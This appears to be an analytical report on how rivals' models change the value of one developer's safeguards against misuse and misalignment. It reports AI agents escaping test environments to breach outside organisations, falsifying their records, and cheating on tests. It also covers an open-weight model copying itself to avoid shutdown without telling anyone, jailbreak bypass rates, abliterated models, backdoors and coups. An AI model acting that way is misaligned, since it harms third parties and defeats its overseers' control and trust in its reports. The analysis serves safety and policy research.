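Meta has reported a similar incident. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists it with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as one of five in which a company's agents left a test environment and reached real organisations. According to *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026), the evaluation partner behind Anthropic's faulty tests also made an error in the Meta case. Shared suppliers are one way developers' failures can become linked, but Meta's checks would be no less useful to the organisation its agents reached.

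In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cross. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the model's hacking safeguards switched off. A misconfiguration therefore cannot explain what the model did. Anthropic did not control the test environment, but it could have trained the model to respect limits more reliably before sharing it, or withheld it and lost an independent check.

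In September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, and OpenAI has apologised. This is the clearest case of a developer's failure harming a foreign government, although press accounts give few details about what the agent was doing or what information it reached. A developer's agents can also put people at risk who are not its customers and who live in countries that cannot regulate it. Better control of OpenAI's agents directly benefits Australian patients, and would benefit them just as much if a Chinese company had released an unsafe model the same day.

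India published a similar account on 15 October. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports an advisory from CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, based on voluntary disclosures by AI companies. During research and testing, the companies' models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. None of the victims had noticed. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the victims. It recommends that developers give an agent access only to the systems its task requires, and automatically stop a run if the agent contacts anyone else's systems. A developer could adopt both measures even if its rivals did not.

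The same advisory describes a second group of attacks, in which criminals deliberately used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says* notes that attacks that once took days took only a few hours with these tools. Victims in both groups may have lost the same kinds of data. But if one toolmaker had blocked the criminals, they could have tried another tool. An AI company that kept its test agents off the internet, however, would have had no break-in to disclose.

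### Chinese models

In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared to have done much the same as the American ones. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that it had broken out of a test environment. The tester, an American start-up called Frontier Security, said the model had gone to the code-sharing site GitHub and found the answers there.

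The incident was less serious than first reported. AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* points out that Frontier Security had left GitHub on the list of sites the model could visit, which the company acknowledged in a correction on 8 August. Kimi K3 cheated on its test, but it read public files and attacked nobody. The episode also shows that step 2 is weaker for models that anyone can download. Moonshot was not running the test and could not have changed the list, so it could affect the outcome only through how it trained the model and its decision to publish it.

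Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen then looked for more serious cases. For *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, they examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry. They identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models behaved in ways that could help a system escape human control. Some agents lied about their abilities to win a simulated business contract, and others fabricated files to hide that they had failed a task. But the journalists found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

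Secrecy may partly explain why fewer such incidents have been reported in China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents there might go unreported, and American companies found several of their own only by searching old records. Chinese systems may also be less capable. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they meet such cases. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees the same warning signs in Chinese systems as in American ones, at a lower level of ability.

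If Xu and Mallen are right, the record fits the expectation that the most capable developers create most of the danger at any given time. American companies caused the publicly known break-ins in which the developer has been identified, so their restraint would have prevented the harm that people actually suffered. The victims would have been no worse off if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, although Schneier says that this would have been an international crisis.

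### How much the incidents can prove

Several of the cases resulted as much from badly designed tests as from misaligned aims. The OpenAI agents faced impossible tasks and had learned in training that cheating could be rewarded. Anthropic's models had been told to attack something and had false information about where they were. OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario", and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally have, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99 percent, although the company describes these experiments as preliminary.

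These incidents still fall within the scope of the argument. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. A model that hacks an outsider to pass a test is misaligned even if it has no hidden goals. But the incidents are weak evidence about a model that has lasting goals of its own and would secretly work against its developer. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to avoid oversight in its four incidents. The OpenAI agents did try to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

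Most of what the public knows comes from the companies responsible. Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, but their investigation mainly covered one week and excluded the earlier incidents in training. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and the investigators say they took care not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They still stand by their conclusions. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate Anthropic's four cases.

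The causes are also only partly understood. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and could not identify a single one. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address it. Until someone knows this, a developer that repairs its test environments can be fairly confident that the same accident won't recur, but much less confident that its models are safe.

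The harm was also tiny compared with the catastrophes the argument mainly concerns. The incidents support step 3 for damage that people can repair, but they don't show how much one developer's caution would matter if a rival were about to cause a permanent loss of control. Still, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work in response, including parts of OpenAI's training.

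Developers' own assessments of present risk are more reassuring, but they have already needed correction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its February Risk Report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors talk to its models. That gap concerned misuse, but a company can overlook a route to misalignment in the same way. Anthropic itself concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to disclose them all.

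## Why the value of misuse safeguards depends on other models

According to steps 5 and 6 of the argument, a safeguard against misuse is worth less when a malicious user can turn to another model, as the criminals in CERT-In's advisory could have done. How much less depends on how good that model is and how many attackers would switch to it.

### The gap between a model and its best substitute

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of attack succeeds 2 percent of the time without AI and 10 percent of the time with help from one developer's unguarded model. The developer then adds a safeguard that stops the model from giving any help. If the attackers have no other model to use, their chance of success falls back to 2 percent, a reduction of 8 percentage points. If an equally good model is freely available, they switch to it and their chance stays at 10 percent, so the safeguard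 makes no difference. If the best substitute gives them a 6 percent chance, the safeguard lowers their chance by 4 points.

Some attackers will not switch. They may not know about the other model, or they may find it too much trouble, and so they go back to working without AI. Let g be the chance of success with the unguarded model, s the chance with the best substitute, b the chance without AI, and f the share of attackers who do not switch. The safeguard then saves

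f(g − b) + (1 − f)(g − s).

| Situation | Chance of success once the safeguard is in place | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 2% | 8 points |
| Substitute that allows 6% | 6% | 4 points |
| Equal substitute, everyone switches | 10% | 0 |
| Equal substitute, 40% of attackers do not switch | 6.8% | 3.2 points |
| Substitute that allows 6%, 40% do not switch | 4.4% | 5.6 points |

These figures assume a safeguard that always works. If attackers get past it one time in five, each saving shrinks by a fifth.

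In the misalignment example, where two models each posed a 10 percent risk of a permanent catastrophe, the rival's carelessness reduced the value of the developer's own precautions by a tenth. With misuse, an equally capable rival with no safeguards can reduce the value of the developer's safeguards to zero.

Reducing misuse risk also depends on developers acting together in a way that reducing misalignment risk does not. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and neither has a safeguard. If one adds a safeguard, attackers move to the other model and the risk stays the same. If the second developer then adds one too, the attackers' chance of success drops from 10 percent to 2 percent, but only because the first safeguard is already in place.

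The developer that can do the most to reduce misuse is the one with the best available model that lacks effective safeguards, because attackers who lose access to that model have to use a worse one. In 2026 that developer has usually been a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

### When a safeguard would be worthless

Williams and colleagues name three conditions under which a company could match an equally capable rival's weaker protections without adding to the total risk of misuse. They doubt that any of the three reliably holds.

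Attackers would have to know that the rival's model can help them. Williams and colleagues question whether they would, because a model's dangerous abilities may not be public and attackers may use a famous model that is less capable. This condition has probably become easier to meet since they wrote. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen had become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face by September 2025. Governments now also publish test results that name the most capable open-weight model for hacking and describe which requests it will carry out, and these results are available to attackers as well as to the defenders who need them.

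Switching would also have to be easy. Williams and colleagues think it probably is in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be relatively hard, since the user may need powerful computers and some skill to set the model up. Price is no obstacle if the developer hosts the model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, 46 dollars with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Those are the developers' advertised prices for models they host themselves, where they could in principle watch for misuse, so an attacker who wants privacy has to own or rent the hardware.

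The 40 percent in the example is a guess, and a real figure would be hard to get because the people involved hide what they are doing. It probably varies with skill. Professional criminals can set up an open-weight model without much difficulty, while an angry amateur may stop at the first refusal. If so, safeguards on well-known models help even when a perfect substitute exists, mostly against unskilled attackers.

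The last condition is that an attacker gains nothing extra by using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, citing an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024).

### Combining a careful model with a careless one

Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write useful code containing a deliberate security flaw, of the kind an attacker might slip into a public software project. They prepared 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases in total. The Claude 3 models, which were among the strongest at the time, nearly always refused. Most of the weaker open-weight models did not refuse but often failed to write working code.

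The attacker in the experiment made an innocent request to Claude for a secure solution to the programming problem, then had the weaker model edit the flaw into it. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in 42.7 percent of cases with the help of Claude 3 Opus. Neither model exceeded 3.3 percent alone, even when Llama did both steps, so the gain came from adding the second model and not from splitting the task.

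The gains varied widely. A smaller Llama model reached only 4 percent with Opus's help, and Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 25 percent alone, rose only to 31. Jones and colleagues also tried a version in which the weak model generates harmless related tasks for the strong one and learns from the answers. They report that combinations also did much better than single models at writing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

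The experiment relied on GPT-4 to mark the results and Claude 3 Opus to write the programming problems, and all of the models are now long out of date. It still shows that a model with weak safeguards cannot always fully replace one with strong safeguards, because an attacker may want to use both.

A safeguard on one model can reduce misuse risk even when an equally useful model has none. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success with either of two unguarded models and a 13 percent chance with both. Guarding one model then lowers the attacker's chance by 3 percentage points.

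Refusals can also be worth less than the simple model predicts, because attackers can combine models. Claude's refusals worked throughout the experiment, but the attacker still got useful help by asking only innocent questions. Suppose the best substitute allows 6 percent alone and 8 percent when a guarded model does the difficult but harmless parts. Refusals then reduce the figure by 2 points instead of the predicted 4. A developer might recover some of the difference by monitoring an account's requests over time or limiting its strongest models to customers it has checked, but a request for a secure file-upload script looks the same from an attacker as from a legitimate customer.

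### How far open-weight models trail

The three conditions concern equally capable models. Whether an attacker can find one depends mainly on open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers face no monitoring, filters or bans.

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model that scores about the same as an open-weight one and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports similar comparisons in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tests a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu.

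| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each time since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

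It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with the leaders. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed since then. But Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its collection *Open-weight models*. Testers also disagree about GLM-5.3. The American government puts it about four months behind the leaders in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Epoch puts it six to seven months behind.

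The formula depends on how much an attacker loses by switching models, which a lag in months does not measure. Some tests come closer. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for its own restricted model, Mythos. On that measure, a safeguard that makes an attacker switch from Mythos to GLM-5.3 cuts their success rate by only about a seventh.

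The loss is much greater for long attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it in six and seven of ten. An attacker who needed to complete the whole attack and had to use Kimi K3 would therefore lose most of the advantage. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

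The simulated network had no defenders, and the models started with access to it, so their success rates would be lower against a well-guarded company. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, which would explain why they do worse on the longer task.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that its data are imperfect. Models may have seen some of the test material in training, too. The security firm Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws planted in public code and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of them, according to Help Net Security's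 *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation inflates the scores of both kinds. A developer that judges its rivals' models by public scores could easily overrate them as substitutes for its own and undervalue its safeguards.

### What a few months are worth

A safeguard on a new model loses its value once an equal substitute is available. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts at an attack would succeed with the new model if it had no safeguard, and that 6 percent would succeed with the best substitute available at release. If the substitute improves steadily and reaches 10 percent after six months, the safeguard lowers the success rate by an average of 2 percentage points over those six months and by nothing afterwards. If 50 groups attempt the attack in that period, the safeguard prevents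 one success on average.

The process starts again with the developer's next model. A company that always guards its newest model delays each new dangerous ability by roughly as long as other models take to catch up, for as long as it stays ahead. Ryan Greenblatt's very uncertain guess is that open-weight models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year. If it is right, a half-year delay would save about 50,000 lives.

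Defenders can also use the time to reduce the harm that follows. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after a two-week delay for safety testing, so restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months.

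Four months may not be long enough to find vulnerabilities, write fixes and get users to install them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. A published fix shows attackers where the vulnerability is, and a model that can exploit it this quickly makes the time between publishing a fix and installing it more dangerous than it used to be.

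Defenders may also benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, pointing out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different victims, since a software company with its own security team can use a few months' warning but a small hospital probably can't.

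Delay also helps more against some kinds of misuse than others. Companies can send a software update to most users within weeks, but nothing comparable protects people against a new pathogen. UK AISI cautions that its estimates cover only hacking, so the lag in biology might be longer or shorter.

### How well current safeguards hold

The formula assumed that the developer's safeguard works and that the substitute has no meaningful safeguard. The second assumption is fairly reasonable for open-weight models. UK AISI explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over who uses a model, and that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse the model's refusal training. The developer also cannot recall copies of the weights after publishing them.

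Even without such tampering, Chinese open-weight models refuse inconsistently. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step and had no obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that retrying a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

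Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, does no better. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and Irregular reports that the model refused none of the attack scenarios in its tests.

The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran this comparison of its own product with a competitor's, so the result calls for some caution, although CAISI's biology results point the same way. Neither shows how well Western safeguards would hold up against a determined expert with months to spend. Companies are most likely to have prepared for simple techniques and public jailbreaks.

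A closed developer has an advantage after a safeguard fails, because it can fix the weakness and ban the people who exploited it. But the safeguard only works if the developer switches it on, which Anthropic failed to do for its contractors' chats. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would escape all of these protections.

The best closed models are probably much harder for an ordinary person to misuse than open-weight models. It is far less certain how much harder they are for a skilled attacker to misuse, and skilled attackers are also the most able to switch to an open-weight model.

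### Whether misuse safeguards are worth the effort

Some safety researchers conclude that people who want to reduce catastrophic risk should generally work on misalignment rather than on a frontier developer's misuse safeguards. Those safeguards cover only misuse of the company's own service, but open-weight models catch up within months, attackers may steal weights, and other companies also sell access to capable models. Preventing misuse at one company is also unlikely to make other companies' models safer, whereas a better alignment method could help several of them.

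The substitution model supports much of this. If nearly all dangerous attackers can switch to an equally capable model after half a year, safeguards on the original are worth little after that. A developer that spent most of its safety budget on refusals and neglected the safety of its own agents would be paying mostly for protection that rivals can undo.

A developer's safeguards may influence its rivals, which is a reason to adopt them beyond the months of delay. With two equal models, guarding one is worth 8 points if the rival guards its model too, and nothing otherwise. If there is a 25 percent chance that the rival will, the first safeguard is worth 2 points on average. It is worth more if adopting it makes the rival more likely to follow, for instance because the developer shows that customers will tolerate it or publishes how it works. One researcher now at Anthropic recalls being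 meaningfully influenced by its practices while working at Google DeepMind, but this is an anecdote about two Western companies with similar outlooks.

Williams and colleagues warn that if companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors', one company lowering its protections could lead the others to quickly lower theirs.

The most important decision for Chinese developers is whether to publish their models' weights, and the recent trend has been towards publishing them. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, began releasing its main models openly in June 2025. They add that the Chinese government has given open-weight models substantial support but may not continue to. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the safeguards on American ones would become much more valuable,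 and companies that had abandoned their safeguards would have to rebuild them.

Some misuse safeguards also reduce misalignment risk. A filter that blocks hacking can stop an attack whether a criminal requested it or the model started it unprompted. Such filters were off both in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and in UK AISI's runs with Claude Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that they would have prevented either case, but both cases suggest that the same filters could reduce both risks. To the extent that they do, they keep part of their value even if every criminal can switch to a rival's model that works just as well, because they still prevent harm by the developer's own agents.

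Safeguards against misuse and misalignment overlap most in monitoring a model's actions, limiting what it can access, and having staff who respond quickly to alerts. They overlap less in defences against jailbreaks, which look for a user's attempt to trick the model. A misaligned agent may do harm in response to an ordinary request, with no trick to detect. A capable one might also know how the filters work and disguise its actions.

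## Cases that fit neither side neatly

The labels "misalignment" and "misuse" only roughly indicate how much one developer's restraint is worth. A better guide is the replacement share, the fraction of the prevented harm that would happen anyway through another model. If a safeguard stops a model from injuring 100 people, but another model then injures 30 of them, the replacement share is 30 percent and the safeguard has spared 70 people.

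In the earlier example of two models that each posed a 10 percent risk of permanent catastrophe, the replacement share was 10 percent. For misuse with an equally good substitute, it was 100 percent if every attacker switched and 60 percent if six in ten did. The share is usually low for misalignment and high for misuse, but there are exceptions in both directions.

### Accidental harm to users

A chatbot that gives a sick person bad advice or encourages a delusion does something its developer did not intend, which is a kind of misalignment. But the user might have come to the same harm with another chatbot.

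Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people ask a chatbot about their health, and that bad advice seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them in a year, or 100 people. The developer then improves the answers until the rate is 1 in a million, or 10 people. This spares 90 of its users, even if a rival's chatbot keeps harming its own users at the old rate.

The safeguard prevents less harm if it drives people away. If the developer reaches the same low rate of harm by refusing many health questions, a fifth of the users might move to a rival whose model is as harmful as the old version. Of those 2 million people, 20 come to harm, along with 8 of the users who stay. The developer's own model then harms 92 fewer people, but the rival's model harms 20, so the safeguard spares 72 and its replacement share is about 22 percent. If the rival's model were five times as dangerous, it would harm 100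 of the people who left, and the safeguard would have made things slightly worse.

People who ask for medical advice want correct answers, so they have no reason to seek out a chatbot that gives wrong ones. Mental illness may be different, because someone with a delusion may prefer a chatbot that agrees with it. I expect a higher replacement share there, though still well below that for a terrorist seeking help.

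Williams and colleagues group these accidents with structural risks, which arise from how AI changes the institutions and incentives around it. Such risks might also grow with each extra deployment of a risky model.

### Open-weight models that other people run

The developer of a closed model can correct a fault after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a closed model that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Outside evaluators found the problem, and the developer could reverse the release. The paper contrasts this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release.

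A developer cannot monitor a model after publishing its weights, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the developer cannot make users install a fix, and that companies building on the model inherit its flaws. Those flaws could include an ability to get around monitoring.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in an open-weight model published in November. The company ran Beam 20 times in each of 16 simulated situations where it could weaken a control over itself, though its task did not require this. Beam never resisted a shutdown or interfered with human oversight of its actions. In one situation, however, it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself to an outside workspace, apparently so that the copy could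 complete the task. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed, and it never told anyone. The test measured how often Beam would try this in an artificial setting, so it provides little evidence about whether Beam would succeed in a real one.

A company that runs Beam with wide access and few checks does not want its agent to copy itself, and would not seek out a model that does. If Reflection AI trained this behavior out of a model before publishing it, that would protect everyone who used the model, whatever flaws the Chinese open-weight models had. So alignment work on an open-weight model can have a low replacement share, even though the developer cannot control who runs it.

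*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a post from early 2025, argues that if even one lab keeps releasing powerful open-weight models, other labs' decisions not to publish theirs make little difference to the risk of losing control, because careless operators need only one model.

Suppose 300 companies run unsupervised agents on one developer's open-weight model, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year. Together they can expect three accidents a year. If the developer aligns its model well enough to cut each company's chance to 0.1 percent, the expected number falls to 0.3, whatever its rivals publish. If it instead withdraws the model and all 300 companies switch to a rival's equally risky one, the number stays at three. If it withdraws the model after aligning it, and the companies make the same switch, the number goes back up to three.

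The case for withholding is stronger when the model is well ahead of its open-weight rivals, because an escaped agent's chance of doing serious damage rises quickly with its ability. Tests at release may also understate that ability. A commenter on the post points out that Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, and that by February 2025 anyone could cheaply train it to reason at length using a thousand worked examples, which nobody could have done when the model came out.

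Some users remove safeguards on purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the model's refusals. This mostly helps people who want to misuse a model, but retraining can also misalign one by accident. In one experiment the post describes, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. Developers can make harmful retraining more difficult, but enough retraining will undo any safeguard. Alignment work on an open-weight model therefore loses value as more users tamper with the model, even if no rival exists.

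Reflection AI judges Beam's risks partly by comparison with similar open-weight models. This makes sense for misuse. The company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous flu virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of that group's points. The trial is weak evidence, as the company acknowledges, but comparing the models is the right test when an attacker could use either. Such comparisons can also help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but they don't justify leaving a flaw like the self-copying in place, because a fix would protect Beam's own users.

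### Stolen weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses the control that a developer of open-weight models gives up voluntarily. Such a theft does not require a sophisticated attacker. In February 2023 Meta shared an early Llama model with selected researchers, and within a week someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

If someone steals a model's weights, they get the alignment trained into the model but not the monitoring, filters and access limits on the developer's servers. A thief who wants an obedient agent has no reason to undo that alignment, although retraining the model for other purposes could damage it.

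Suppose a developer's own use of its model carries a 10 percent risk of a permanent catastrophe. There is also a 20 percent chance that a careless state steals the weights, and a 10 percent chance that the stolen copy would then cause the catastrophe. Theft therefore carries a 2 percent risk, and the total risk is 11.8 percent.

| What the developer does | Risk from its own use | Risk from a stolen copy | Total |
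|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Monitors and restricts its own use | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Aligns the model itself | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The precautions in the second row keep nearly all their value despite the theft, but two thirds of the remaining risk now comes from the stolen copy. The third row assumes that alignment works equally well in the thief's hands, which is optimistic.

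Better security is harder to value. A state that fails to steal one developer's weights may steal a rival's, if the rival's model is about as good and less well protected. So security has a high replacement share when several developers hold similar models, even if the harm it is meant to prevent is an accidental loss of control. It is worth most at the developer with the best model, because a thief who fails there can only steal a weaker one.

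### A model that someone sets loose on purpose

In April 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT on top of AutoGPT, an early tool for turning a language model into an agent, and told it to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". It did no serious damage. The post on open models cites it as a sign that people will eventually try every use of AI agents, however destructive.

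If a capable agent escaped in this way, the people trying to stop it would face much the same loss of control as if no one had ordered the escape. But the order matters a great deal to a developer choosing safeguards beforehand. The person who gave it can choose among models, so a refusal has a high replacement share once an equally good open-weight model exists. Training a model to follow its user's intentions more faithfully does not help here and could make the agent more dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

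However, a substitute model has to be capable enough for the task. An agent that must survive on its own while people try to shut it down needs far more ability than a model that answers questions about poisons. While only the best closed models have that ability, a refusal by their developers leaves almost no substitute. Once open-weight models catch up, the refusal will have delayed such agents by some months.

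A developer's other work may also limit the damage from an agent it had no part in launching. A safety researcher who replied to the post argues that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, because those models can defend against attacks from uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources.

### Misuse with no substitute

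If only one model can support a certain attack, a safeguard on that model reduces risk as much as it would if its developer had no rivals. In the earlier example, that reduction is the full 8 percentage points.

Periods when only one developer has a dangerous capability tend to be short. Conger recounts in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI soon followed Anthropic's restricted Mythos with its own hacking model, and that Google announced one in July. Neither immediately gave criminals a substitute for Mythos, because both companies also limited access at first. A rival's equally capable model lowers the value of a safeguard only if attackers can use that model. But OpenAI later made its model more widely available, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 followed in August.

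Insiders are a more lasting exception. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group that controls superhuman AI might use it to seize power. They point out that this would happen in almost the same way as an AI takeover, except that the AI would act for the group instead of for itself. They consider the danger about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected.

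A group attempting a coup from inside a leading developer would be using models that nobody outside can get. If the developer stopped them, they could not continue with a rival's system, because the rival would not give them that kind of access. Suppose that two developers each have a 2 percent risk of such a coup and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one coup is then 3.96 percent, and a developer that eliminates its own risk lowers it by 1.96 points. The replacement share is 2 percent, the same as for two equally likely loss-of-control events.

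A safeguard against a coup has to work against the developer's own staff, which rules out a filter that they can switch off. Logs that an independent team reviews would be better, as would a model trained to refuse to help anyone, including its makers, seize power. Making the model more obedient to the company would reduce the risk of an AI takeover but could make a coup easier.

### Ngo's case for dropping the categories

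In his 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argued that the distinction between misuse and misalignment is not very useful for either technical work or governance. He called the talk a provocation, and it drew on research he had done at OpenAI.

He pairs technical problems from the two lists. Monitoring what an AI does requires much the same tools as monitoring what its users do. A model that suddenly abandons its usual behaviour because it was deceiving its developer all along looks much like a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted. An AI that sends a secret message to another AI to make it misbehave is doing roughly what a person does in a jailbreak.

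Ngo is probably right that the same work often helps with both. The backdoor example also shows that the label "misuse" can be a poor guide to a safeguard's value. An attacker who plants a trigger in the model a bank uses wants that bank's agent to misbehave, and can't achieve this by switching to a more compliant model, because the bank chose the model. The same is true of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for someone else's agent to follow. Protecting one's own model against these attacks has a fairly low replacement share, although a thief who only wants money may move on to a bank with a weaker model.

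Ngo argues that who the actor is matters more than the category. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists with open-weight models. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, so open models might be useful mainly for defence. A refusal by an American model does almost nothing to stop a state that can use a good model of its own instead, but it may stop an amateur who gives up easily, even though both cases are misuse.

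He makes the same point about misalignment. The threat from a misaligned model differs greatly depending on whether it runs on a server in the Bahamas, serves a million people for a company, or is deployed throughout a major military. The military case resembles the open-weight one. If a developer refused to supply the military, a rival would probably take the contract, but supplying a better-aligned model would reduce the danger directly.

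Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would count. He says we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

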